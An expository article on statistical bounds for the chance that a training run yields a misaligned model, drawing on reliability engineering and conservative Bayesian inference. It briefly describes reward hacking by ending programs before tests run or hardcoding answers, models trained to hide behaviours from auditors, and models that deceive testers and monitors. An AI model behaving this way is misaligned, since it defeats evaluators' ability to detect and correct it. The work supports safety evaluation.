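# Statistical methods for bounding rare misalignment probabilities from few expensive training runs

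## The probability in question and why few runs are available

Training a large AI model is partly random, so a developer who repeats the same procedure gets a different model each time. Some of those models may be misaligned, meaning they act on aims their developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving users or undermining the people who supervise them. The run-level probability, p, is the chance that one more run of the same procedure produces a misaligned model. If p is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, a developer who can afford only a handful of runs will most likely see no misaligned models, and has to bound p from other evidence. Several of the methods for doing this come from reliability engineering, which studies parts that almost never fail, and from physics, where researchers simulate events too rare to wait for.

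### Runs, configurations and seeds

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure and produces one model. For a language model, it usually starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and continues with post-training, in which fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning (training by reward) shape its behaviour. A run's configuration is the set of choices that define it, such as the data mix, the reward function, the learning rate (how far each step moves the model's weights) and the number of steps. The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices.

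In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the seed by retraining small language models with the same code, data and settings, changing only the seeds for the initial weights and for the composition of each batch of text. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into training sequences, so a new seed produces sequences that appear in no other run. Reinforcement learning adds more randomness, because the model samples its own attempts at each task and is rewarded only for what it happens to try. Parallel chips add a small amount too, because they may sum numbers in a different order, and so round them differently, even when the seed stays the same. The combined effect can be large. In one 35-billion-parameter fine-tune, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found more variation between seeds than from any change of data or recipe it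 tested.

### Which models count, and what may vary

Much of the evidence on misaligned runs concerns two phenomena. One is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. In the coding problems used for training in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), a model could end the program before any test ran or write the expected answers into its code.

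Emergent misalignment is broad misaligned behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Reward hacking can also trigger it. In Jose and Stastny's runs, misalignment rose as the models learned to hack, but did not rise in runs where the models never learned to.

Neither phenomenon has a natural boundary between misaligned runs and other runs, so p is undefined until someone states a criterion for misalignment. A run is misaligned if its final model meets that criterion. Researchers usually begin by classifying single responses. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) follows Betley and colleagues in having a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Nadaf counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30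 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

A further rule is needed to decide from the scores whether a whole run is misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, collected 720 responses from each version, and declared emergent misalignment when the difference in mean score was statistically significant. By that rule, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was misaligned on one seed and not on the other. Collecting more responses per model makes smaller differences significant, so under this rule p would rise even if the models stayed the same. A fixed threshold avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Jose and Stastny gave each model an overall misalignment score, and their five ordinary reward-hacking runs scored between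 0.25 and 0.36. All five would count as misaligned with a threshold of 0.2, and none would with a threshold of 0.4.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) shows the same sensitivity for single responses. Misalignment rates changed as the threshold moved from 50 to 90, although the comparison between models before and after fine-tuning still held. But p is an absolute quantity, so it depends on the threshold. It also depends on the choice of questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on the 48 they had registered in advance. A usable criterion therefore specifies the questions, the judge and the threshold, and the developer chooses all three before looking at any results.

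The other decision is what may vary between runs. p describes reruns of one exact configuration if only the seed varies, but a broader procedure, such as a company's usual method of training, if data and settings vary too. The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose a developer picks one of ten learning rates at random, and one of the ten produces a misaligned model in a tenth of runs while the other nine never do. Over the whole procedure p is 0.01, but once the learning rate is known p is either 0.1 or zero.

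Training settings can affect whether a model becomes misaligned. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, showed no emergent misalignment after 8 steps of fine-tuning and clear misalignment after 40, on both seeds. With GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed about three quarters of the misalignment. Human interventions are also part of the training procedure. If engineers would rewind a run whose error suddenly jumps, the p that matters to them is the probability under a procedure that includes rewinding.

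### Ten thousand responses from one model

The response-level rate is the share of one trained model's responses that are misaligned. It is easy to confuse with p because both are small probabilities of misaligned behaviour. If a developer trains one model, collects ten thousand responses and finds 300 of them misaligned, the estimated response-level rate is 3%. The standard deviation of this estimate, which is the square root of its variance, measures how much the estimate would vary if the developer repeatedly drew ten thousand responses from the same model. If the responses are independent, it is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 10,000), or about 0.0017, so the estimate is probably within a third of a percentage point of the model's true rate.

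The same ten thousand responses amount to a single observation for estimating p, because they all come from one run. If the developer had found no misalignment in them, the run would have counted as clean. At 95% confidence, one clean run rules out only values of p above 0.95.

Most published work on rare failures of language models concerns the response-level rate or something close to it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict which failures will appear when a model handles up to a thousand times more queries than its developers tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) deals with harmful answers to a given query, some of which appear only after 10,000 or more samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics to a model's outputs, and *Estimating Rare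 Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probabilities of individual rare events. All of this work concerns the behaviour of an existing model, not the chance that the next run produces a worse one.

Even for one model, the number of responses can overstate the evidence. In one of Nadaf's tests, 5,200 judged responses came from only eight distinct questions, or 650 per question. Answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so treating all 5,200 as independent would not change the estimate but could make its standard deviation look about 25 times too small (the square root of 650). Nadaf therefore uses the question as the unit of analysis.

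That still leaves out the variation between training runs, which Nadaf handles separately. Analysts often use the bootstrap to put an interval around a result. They draw many random resamples of the test questions and recompute the result on each, keeping the trained models the same. The interval therefore covers variation from the choice of questions but not from retraining the models. For results that compare separately trained models, Nadaf adds a second variance term, based on the spread between models trained on different seeds. Some training conditions had only one seed, which is too few to estimate that spread, so Nadaf assigns them the pooled value from the conditions with several seeds. This assumes that all the conditions vary about equally.

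The added term was small. Nadaf measured the rise in the log-probability a model gives a set of prepared misaligned answers, in nats (natural-log units). The pooled standard deviation between seeds was 0.21 nats, while the main result was 12.6 nats with an interval 6.7 nats wide. The small standard deviation does not rule out rare misaligned runs, because the measure is not a misalignment rate and a few seeds per condition show only how much ordinary runs vary. If one run in a hundred behaved quite differently, those few seeds would almost certainly not include it, and the standard deviation would look the same.

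Jose and Stastny compute the error bars in their main chart by resampling test results pooled over four or five runs. An appendix gives intervals across runs, along with tests that compare the average score of each run.

### Upper confidence bounds

The simplest estimate of p from the runs themselves is the fraction that are misaligned, but this is almost useless when misalignment is rare and there are few runs. If p is 0.01 and a developer completes ten independent runs, the chance that none is misaligned is 0.99¹⁰, so the estimate would be zero about 90% of the time. The variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n for n runs, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 in this example, about three times p.

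An upper confidence bound is more informative. It is calculated so that, over repeated studies, it falls below the true p at most a stated share of the time, often 5%. Ten clean runs give a 95% bound of about 0.26, so the data are compatible with a procedure that goes wrong one time in four. The 95% is the method's success rate over many studies, not the probability that p is below 0.26, which would require a prior belief about p to calculate. A bound of 1 would never fall below p, so the difficulty is to get a low bound while keeping the guarantee.

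### What a run costs

More full runs would lower the bound, but at the largest scale each one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million. It multiplied 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of roughly $2 an hour, and a second calculation from chip depreciation and electricity gave the same median. The estimate is rough because the number of chip-hours is based largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run and estimated that training compute for frontier language models was growing about fivefold a year.

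Company budgets limit how many times a run can be repeated at that price. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of all its released models combined. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's total compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter.

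The table shows each budget divided by the Grok 4 cost estimate. That estimate and the budgets are for different companies, so the results are useful mainly as orders of magnitude.

| Budget, if all of it went to repeats | Full runs at $490 million | Chance of seeing a misaligned run if p = 0.01 | Same chance if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, R&D compute, 2024: $5 billion | 10 | 10% | 1% |
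| Anthropic, training, research and internal use, first half of 2026: $5.93 billion | 12 | 11% | 1% |
| Anthropic, all compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026: $10 billion | 20 | 18% | 2% |

No developer would spend its whole research budget on copies of one model, and a tenth of Anthropic's half-year figure would pay for only one repeat. Lowering the 95% bound to 0.01 takes about 300 clean runs, which at this price would cost $147 billion, or well over three years of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate. Repeating only the post-training stage is cheaper, but the repeats share one pretrained model, so they are not independent samples of the full procedure.

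Compute limits this kind of work at much smaller scales too. Van der Wal and colleagues had ten seeds for each of five model sizes and stopped at 410 million parameters because of the compute required.

### Why 1 in 100 matters

A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 responses has failures scattered across its use, whereas a misaligned run puts the same flawed model behind every conversation, and a widely deployed model may answer billions of requests. Developers and their competitors also train more than one model each. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. If each came from one independent run with a misalignment probability of p = 0.01, the chance of at least one misaligned model would be 26% among 30 models and 87% among 200. With p = 0.001, the chances would be 3% and 18%.

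Even if a developer can test a model before releasing it, how much a passed test should reassure the developer depends on p. Tests can miss misalignment, and a model that deceives people may behave well during testing. Suppose that testing catches nine misaligned models in ten. With p = 0.01, about one run in 1,000 would then yield a misaligned model that passes, and with p = 0.1, about one in 100 would.

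## Bounds from counting failures in independent runs

A developer who trains n models the same way and finds no misalignment in any of them can bound p from the count alone. The basic calculation assumes that the runs are independent and share the same p, that the developer fixed n in advance and counted every run, and that the test for misalignment is always correct. Real training programmes violate all of these assumptions, which usually weakens the bound.

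### A clean record

If a run is misaligned with probability p, it is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten runs this is 90% if p is 0.01, 35% if p is 0.1 and 3% if p is 0.3. Ten clean runs would therefore be surprising if p were 0.3 and quite ordinary if p were 0.01. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

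(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so the bound after ten clean runs is 0.259. If the true p is higher than that, all ten runs will be clean less than 5% of the time, so the developer will rarely report a bound that is too low.

| Clean runs (n) | 95% upper bound on p | Approximation 3/n | Chance of at least one misaligned run if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
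| 1 | 95% | 300% | 1% |
| 3 | 63% | 100% | 3% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 10% |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% | 45% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | nearly 100% |

The last column reverses the calculation by assuming a value of p and finding the chance of seeing at least one misaligned run. If p is 1%, a developer needs 69 runs for that chance to reach 50% and 299 runs for it to reach 95%. The bound also falls to 1% at 299 runs, because both figures come from 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

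Samples this large are practical when testing finished systems. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same formula to harmful responses and finds that bounding their rate at 1% takes 299 prompts, while bounding it at 0.1% takes 2,995. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) likewise requires 2,995 human-written documents with no false alarms to show that a detector of AI-written text wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000.

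The 95% level is a convention, and a developer can get a smaller upper bound by accepting less confidence. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), an industrial standard for samples in which inspectors find no defects, mentions a suggestion to report several levels together. For ten runs with no failures, the upper bound is 6.7% at 50% confidence, 21% at 90%, 26% at 95% and 37% at 99%.

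A short clean record does little to distinguish one small value of p from another. Ten runs are all clean 99% of the time if p is 0.1% and 90% of the time if p is 1%, so a developer who thought these two values equally likely beforehand should still put 48% probability on the higher one afterwards. One misaligned run among the ten would be much stronger evidence, since it is about nine times as likely if p is 1% as if p is 0.1%. Kaur compares a failure rate with half that rate and finds that a clean result is the stronger evidence when the rates are high, and a single failure is stronger when they are low. By Kaur's formula, the switch for ten trials comes when the larger rate is about 7%.

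### The rule of three

Taking logarithms of the equation above gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n, which is the approximation in the table's third column. Louis published on the problem in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this rule widely known among doctors with a 1983 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

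*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from that paper. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A later report covered 167 patients given a new agent, none of whom had reacted. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show, at 95% confidence, that the new agent was no worse.

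*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the risk per operation ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

The rule fails for small n because the bound is then a large probability, and ln(1 − p) is no longer close to −p. Since −ln(1 − p) is larger than p, 3/n always overstates the bound. At ten runs the error is small (30% instead of 26%). At three runs the rule gives 100%, which rules nothing out, although the exact bound is 63%, and at one run it gives 300%, which is not a possible probability. There is therefore no reason to use the rule for a handful of training runs. Eypasch recommends it for n above 30, and Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals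 for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial, Poisson and Hypergeometric Distributions*, recommends it only from about 100.

### When some runs are misaligned

Clopper and Pearson extended the calculation to any number of failures in 1934. Scholz derives their bound from a series of tests. For each candidate value of p, work out the probability of seeing as few failures as the developer saw, or fewer. If this is 5% or less, reject the candidate. The upper bound is the point where rejection begins. With no failures, this is the equation already solved. With one failure in ten runs, it is

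(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.05,

where the first term is the probability of no failures and the second is the probability of exactly one. The solution is about 0.39. Two failures in ten would raise the bound to 0.51. A developer aiming for a bound of 1% needs 473 runs if one of them turns out misaligned, compared with 299 if none does.

The guarantee holds for every value of p and every number of runs, but the bound is often higher than it needs to be because failures come in whole numbers. The lowest 95% bound that ten runs can produce is 26%, when all ten are clean. If the true p is below 26%, the bound is therefore correct every time, not just 95% of the time. Ten runs also cannot show, by this method, that p is at most 1%, or even at most 20%.

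A common textbook alternative computes the upper bound by adding a multiple of the estimated standard deviation to the observed failure rate. When no run fails, both are zero, so the bound is zero too. Scholz shows that the method's true coverage falls towards zero as p approaches zero, which makes it unsuitable for rare misalignment.

Some software reports a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. After ten clean runs, its upper end solves (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 31%, compared with 26% for the one-sided bound. Its lower end is zero, which can never be above the true p, so half of the permitted error goes unused. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) makes this criticism. The two-sided method needs 23% more clean runs to reach the same bound, or 13 instead of ten after rounding up. A developer worried only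 about p being too high should use the one-sided bound.

### A uniform prior

To put a probability on the next run being misaligned, a developer needs a prior, a distribution of belief about p before any runs. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, under which every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After n clean runs, Bayes' rule multiplies this flat curve by (1 − p)ⁿ, and the probability that p exceeds some value u becomes (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this to 5% gives the earlier equation with n + 1 in place of n, so the uniform prior acts like one extra clean run. After ten clean runs, there is a 95% probability that p is below 24%, close to the confidence bound of 26%.

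The chance that the next run is misaligned is the average of p over the updated curve, which is 1/(n + 2) after n clean runs. That is one in three after one clean run and one in twelve, or about 8%, after ten.

These figures depend heavily on the uniform prior, which puts half its probability on values of p above 0.5. Winkler and colleagues consider this unreasonable for an event that everyone expects to be rare. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also describe as noninformative, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and lowers the 95% limit after ten clean runs to about 17%. Priors with still more weight at the extremes can bring the limit as close to zero as one likes. The choice of prior would hardly matter with plenty of data, but it strongly affects the result when there are only ten runs and no failures. A developer who wants a probability is better off with a prior based on evidence.

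Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, avoid priors and seek an estimate that limits the worst-case error. With no failures in n runs, their estimate is roughly 1/(2.5n), or 4% after ten runs. This is about half what a uniform prior would give.

### Tests that miss misaligned models

So far a clean run has been one whose model really is aligned. In practice it is a run in which the developer's tests found nothing. Suppose the tests catch a misaligned model with probability s and never raise a false alarm. A run then fails the tests with probability s × p, so the clean-run bound applies to that product, and the bound on p itself is

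p ≤ (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s.

If the tests catch half of all misaligned models, ten clean runs give an upper bound on p of 52%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 598 clean runs, compared with 299 if the tests catch every misaligned model. If they catch less than 26%, the formula gives a bound above 100%, so ten clean runs rule out nothing. ASTM uses the same correction for inspectors who overlook defects. In its example of 400 moulded plastic parts, a 10% miss rate raises the 90% confidence bound only from 0.57% to 0.64%.

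Tests for hidden misalignment may miss far more than that. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 language models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses at its behaviour, succeeding if at least one was correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% using its best tool, which had a second model write varied passages for the target to continue. If s equals these rates, ten clean runs allow p to be as high as 73% and 45%, respectively.

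The success rate also depended on how the model had acquired its behaviour. The best tool reached 87% on one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. A developer does not know in advance how a model would become misaligned, so it is hard to say which rate applies. The agent in these experiments had also been told that there was something to find, and it was not penalised for wrong guesses.

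A developer can measure s by planting known cases. ASTM recommends "salting" a batch with real defects to check that inspectors record them. Kaur similarly calls for a positive control, a model known to have the problem, and finds that AI companies almost never report how often their tests catch one. If tests catch eight of ten planted models, the lower 95% confidence bound on s is 49%, so p could again be as high as 52%. Since either bound could be wrong, confidence in this limit on p drops to 90%. Planted models may also be easier to catch than real ones. Kaur notes that if the real model behaves well because it detects a test, the control overstates how well the test works.

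Counting a false alarm as a misaligned run makes the bound too high, which is a safer error than making it too low. The developer can investigate each alarm and dismiss the false ones, but every real case dismissed by mistake lowers s.

### Abandoned and restarted runs

Engineers often stop runs that are going badly, and leaving those runs out of the count can hide failures. Suppose a developer starts twelve runs, abandons two because the models behaved oddly midway, and finds the other ten clean. Ten clean runs give a bound of 26%. If the two abandoned runs would have produced misaligned models, the correct count is two failures in twelve and the bound is 44%. A developer who cannot tell what would have happened can count the abandoned runs as failures and report the higher figure.

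This is unnecessary if the reason for stopping had nothing to do with the model, such as a power cut. It is also unnecessary if the developer decided in advance to stop any run whose reward suddenly jumps, and will apply the same rule to every future model. The bound then applies to models whose runs the rule does not stop, but not to a later run that engineers finish despite a jump because they cannot afford to start again.

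In the extreme case, a developer retrains until a model passes the tests and reports only that model. The reported record then contains no failures, whatever p is.

### Deciding when to stop

The bounds above also assume that the developer chose the number of runs before seeing any results. Suppose p is 0.3 and a developer wants to report a bound below 0.3. Nine runs without a failure would be enough, and this happens 4% of the time. If one of the nine fails, the developer could continue to 14 runs, where one failure still gives a bound below 0.3. If there are too many failures for that, the developer could continue to 19 runs, where two failures are allowed, and then to 24, where three are. Each calculation on its own has at most a 5% chance of giving a false bound, but a developer prepared to go through all four stages reports one 9.5% of the time.

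*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports the same problem in rankings of language models. Two standard methods had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6% when analysts checked simulated results once, at a planned point. Neither method's guarantee held when analysts checked repeatedly as the results came in.

The same data can give different bounds depending on when the developer planned to stop. If the developer planned ten runs and only the tenth was misaligned, the bound is 39%. If the developer planned to stop at the first misaligned run, and that was the tenth, the bound is calculated from the nine clean runs before it and is 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or 28%.

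Work by Herbert Robbins in the 1960s led to bounds that remain valid whenever the developer stops adding runs. Pace and Salvan (2020) explain the construction in *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences*. For each candidate value of p, the method compares the probability of the observed results with the average of that probability over all possible values, using weights chosen in advance. It keeps the candidate if its probability is at least 5% of the average. At the true p, the ratio of the average to the candidate's probability behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, starting at 1. The method wrongly discards the true p only if this ratio exceeds 20, and the chance that this ever happens is at most one in 20. That limit applies to the whole sequence of runs, so the bound holds no matter when or why the developer stops.

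With equal weights, the average probability of n clean runs is 1/(n + 1), so the method keeps every p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.05/(n + 1). After ten clean runs, the upper bound on p is 42%, compared with 26% for a fixed plan. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 984 clean runs instead of 299.

Much of this penalty comes from the choice of weights. The guarantee holds for any positive weights, so a developer who expects p to be small can put most of the weight on small values. With weights proportional to (1 − p)⁹⁹, under which p averages about 1%, ten clean runs give a bound of 27%, and a bound of 1% takes 472 clean runs. The drawback is a higher bound if several runs turn out misaligned, which matters little to a developer who expects few failures and wants to be free to add runs later.

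*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) derives one-sided and two-sided bounds of this kind for yes-or-no outcomes. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) proves that a developer who uses these bounds can stop as soon as the upper bound falls below a chosen threshold, and will wrongly declare p to be below that threshold at most 5% of the time. E-values, a related tool, also permit early stopping, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on them to audit AI systems.

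### Runs that share a recipe

Runs that share data, code and settings are independent only given that recipe. The bound accounts for any flaw in the shared data, because the data is part of the recipe.

A bound from runs of one recipe can be wrong when a developer applies it to a wider range of recipes. Suppose that half of the recipes a company might choose always produce misaligned models and the other half never do, so that p is 0.5 across the whole range. Ten runs of one randomly chosen recipe will all be clean half the time, whereas ten independent runs with p = 0.5 would all be clean only about once in 1,000 attempts. Each time the ten runs were clean, the developer would report an upper bound of 26% for the whole range, so the reported bound would be wrong half the time. To learn about the range of recipes, the developer has to sample recipes as well as seeds.

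Even runs of the same recipe need separate randomness throughout. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to the failures of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and gives every test episode its own random starting state and noise so that the episodes are independent. For red-team tests, Kaur requires each repetition to start from the beginning, with nothing carried over from the last. Training runs that continue from a shared checkpoint do not meet that standard, so ten of them give less information than ten independent runs.

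The bound also stops applying when the training procedure changes. ASTM limits its formula to a process in statistical control, meaning one that keeps producing items in the same way. A factory may do that for years, but AI developers change their data, reward functions and model sizes from one generation to the next. After such a change, they have no clean runs of the new procedure, and any reassurance from the old runs depends on how similar the two procedures are.

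## Combining clean runs with prior evidence

Ten clean runs leave open the possibility that p is as high as 26%. A developer who wants to claim 1% or less needs other evidence, such as results from earlier projects or an analysis of the training procedure. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear reactor software have faced this problem for decades, because they must vouch for systems they cannot test for long enough. Their formulas for finished software also work for training runs if each run is treated as one test.

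### How long a test would have to last

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines software whose failure could kill people. Such software was typically required to have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. A program that barely meets this requirement fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours of operation. Testing several copies at once shortens the expected wait for the first failure, but not enough to make testing practical.

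| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli add that cost rarely allows more than ten copies, and that a single failure would still be too little data for a reliable estimate. For training runs, the targets for p are much less strict, but each trial costs far more. If p is 1 in 1,000, it takes 1,000 runs on average to get the first misaligned one, and running them in parallel saves time but not money.

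Some engineers hoped to avoid the wait by using the history of bugs they had already fixed. A reliability growth model fits a trend to the failure rate across successive fixes and uses that trend to estimate the rate after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six programs from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.00077 after the sixth. In the fitted trend, each fix reduced the failure probability to about a quarter of its previous value.

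At ten inputs per second, the mission requirement allows a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The trend reaches that level after 23 fixes. However, engineers can only fix a bug they have seen, and the 23rd bug would appear about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these figures assume that the trend continues unchanged far beyond the data.

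Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why the returns diminish. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In one military-style command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the bugs would each appear only once in roughly 5,000 years of use.

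The last fix may also have introduced a new fault, and the earlier history provides little evidence about whether it did. Littlewood therefore recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only its operation since the fix. A developer who finds a misaligned run, changes the reward function and trains again is in the same position, even if several successive changes have each improved the results.

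Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a more cautious rule from 1997, which keeps the failure in the count and assumes the fix changed nothing. Under Littlewood's rule, ten clean runs after a fix give an upper bound of 26% on p. The more cautious rule also counts the misaligned run before the fix, which raises the bound to 36%.

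### Why the other evidence has to be strong

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a test without failures can show by itself. If an observer starts with no preference between failure rates, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Similarly, for training runs under a uniform prior, the chance that the next m runs are all clean after n clean runs is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), so after ten clean runs there is an even chance that the next eleven will all be clean.

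They then worked backwards to find the prior belief that would justify a strong claim. In their example, the system needs an even chance of surviving a million hours, but engineers have tested it for only 1,000. Under two priors that lead to this conclusion, the observer must already have given the system a 45.8% or 49.9% chance of lasting that long. The test adds very little, so nearly all of the confidence has to come from earlier evidence.

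One source of prior evidence is the track record of the development method. Littlewood and Strigini treat each past project as a trial with the same chance of success. This model fits a training procedure well, since the procedure is a development method and each run yields a new product. With a uniform prior, ten successes in ten projects give the next project a 92% chance of success, far short of 99.9%. The estimate also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

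Another approach is to combine several safeguards and multiply their failure probabilities, which requires the failures to be independent. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written programs that vote on each output, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong. If each program fails independently on one input in a million, the system fails on about three in a trillion. But independence is hard to justify. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, and different programmers make similar mistakes.

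The same objection applies to a developer who assumes that one run in ten produces a misaligned model, that testing misses one in ten of these models, and that monitoring misses one in ten of the models that testing missed. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 1,000, but a model that can deceive its testers may well deceive the monitors too. Showing that the safeguards fail independently would take about as much data as measuring their combined failure rate directly.

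Littlewood and Strigini expected that good evidence about the process and a long clean test would together give more confidence than either alone, though not dramatically more. They objected that people usually combined such evidence informally, and later work has made the calculation explicit.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Updating a belief about p with Bayes' rule normally requires a complete prior distribution, with a weight for every possible value of p. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, point out that experts find it hard to supply even one or two points on this distribution. Analysts often choose a convenient curve that passes through those points. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that this adds unjustified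 assumptions, which is dangerous when there are few or no failures.

Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference as an alternative. The analyst states only beliefs they can defend, such as 80% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with that statement. The analyst finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test results and reports that confidence level.

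In the simplest case, the developer assigns probability θ to p being zero, meaning the procedure never produces a misaligned model, and does not specify how the remaining probability, 1 − θ, is spread over other values of p. The aim is to find the lowest confidence the developer could have, after n clean runs, that p is at most some limit b.

As with the uniform prior, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each value of p by (1 − p)ⁿ. The belief that p is zero therefore keeps its full weight of θ. Any belief between zero and b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts none there. Belief above b counts against the claim, and it keeps the most weight where a clean record is most likely, which is just above b. The worst prior therefore puts all the remaining belief there, where its weight becomes (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ. The lowest confidence is the share of the total weight that lies at zero:

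θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ).

With θ at 50% and b at 1%, ten clean runs raise the developer's confidence from 50% to 52.5%, and 299 clean runs raise it to about 95%. The table gives results for other values of θ.

| Prior belief that p is zero (θ) | Confidence that p ≤ 1% after ten clean runs | Confidence that p ≤ 10% after ten clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence that p ≤ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
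| 10% | 10.9% | 24% | 512 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 74% | 293 |
| 80% | 81.6% | 92% | 156 |
| 90% | 90.9% | 96% | 75 |
| 95% | 95.5% | 98% | 0 |

A developer who wants 95% confidence in the 1% limit after ten clean runs must start with a prior confidence θ of at least 94.5% in that limit. Littlewood and Strigini found the same difficulty with their million-hour system.

A belief that p is exactly zero may be hard to defend. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues apply the idea to programs simple enough that they might never fail in their intended setting, and training a large neural network is not simple. A developer can instead state a probability θ that p is at most some small value ε, such as 0.1%. The worst prior then puts this belief at exactly ε, so its weight after n clean runs is θ(1 − ε)ⁿ. With θ still at 50%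 and ε at 0.1%, confidence in the 1% limit is 52.3% after ten clean runs and 93.7% after 299. Assuming a small ε instead of zero makes little difference as long as the runs are independent.

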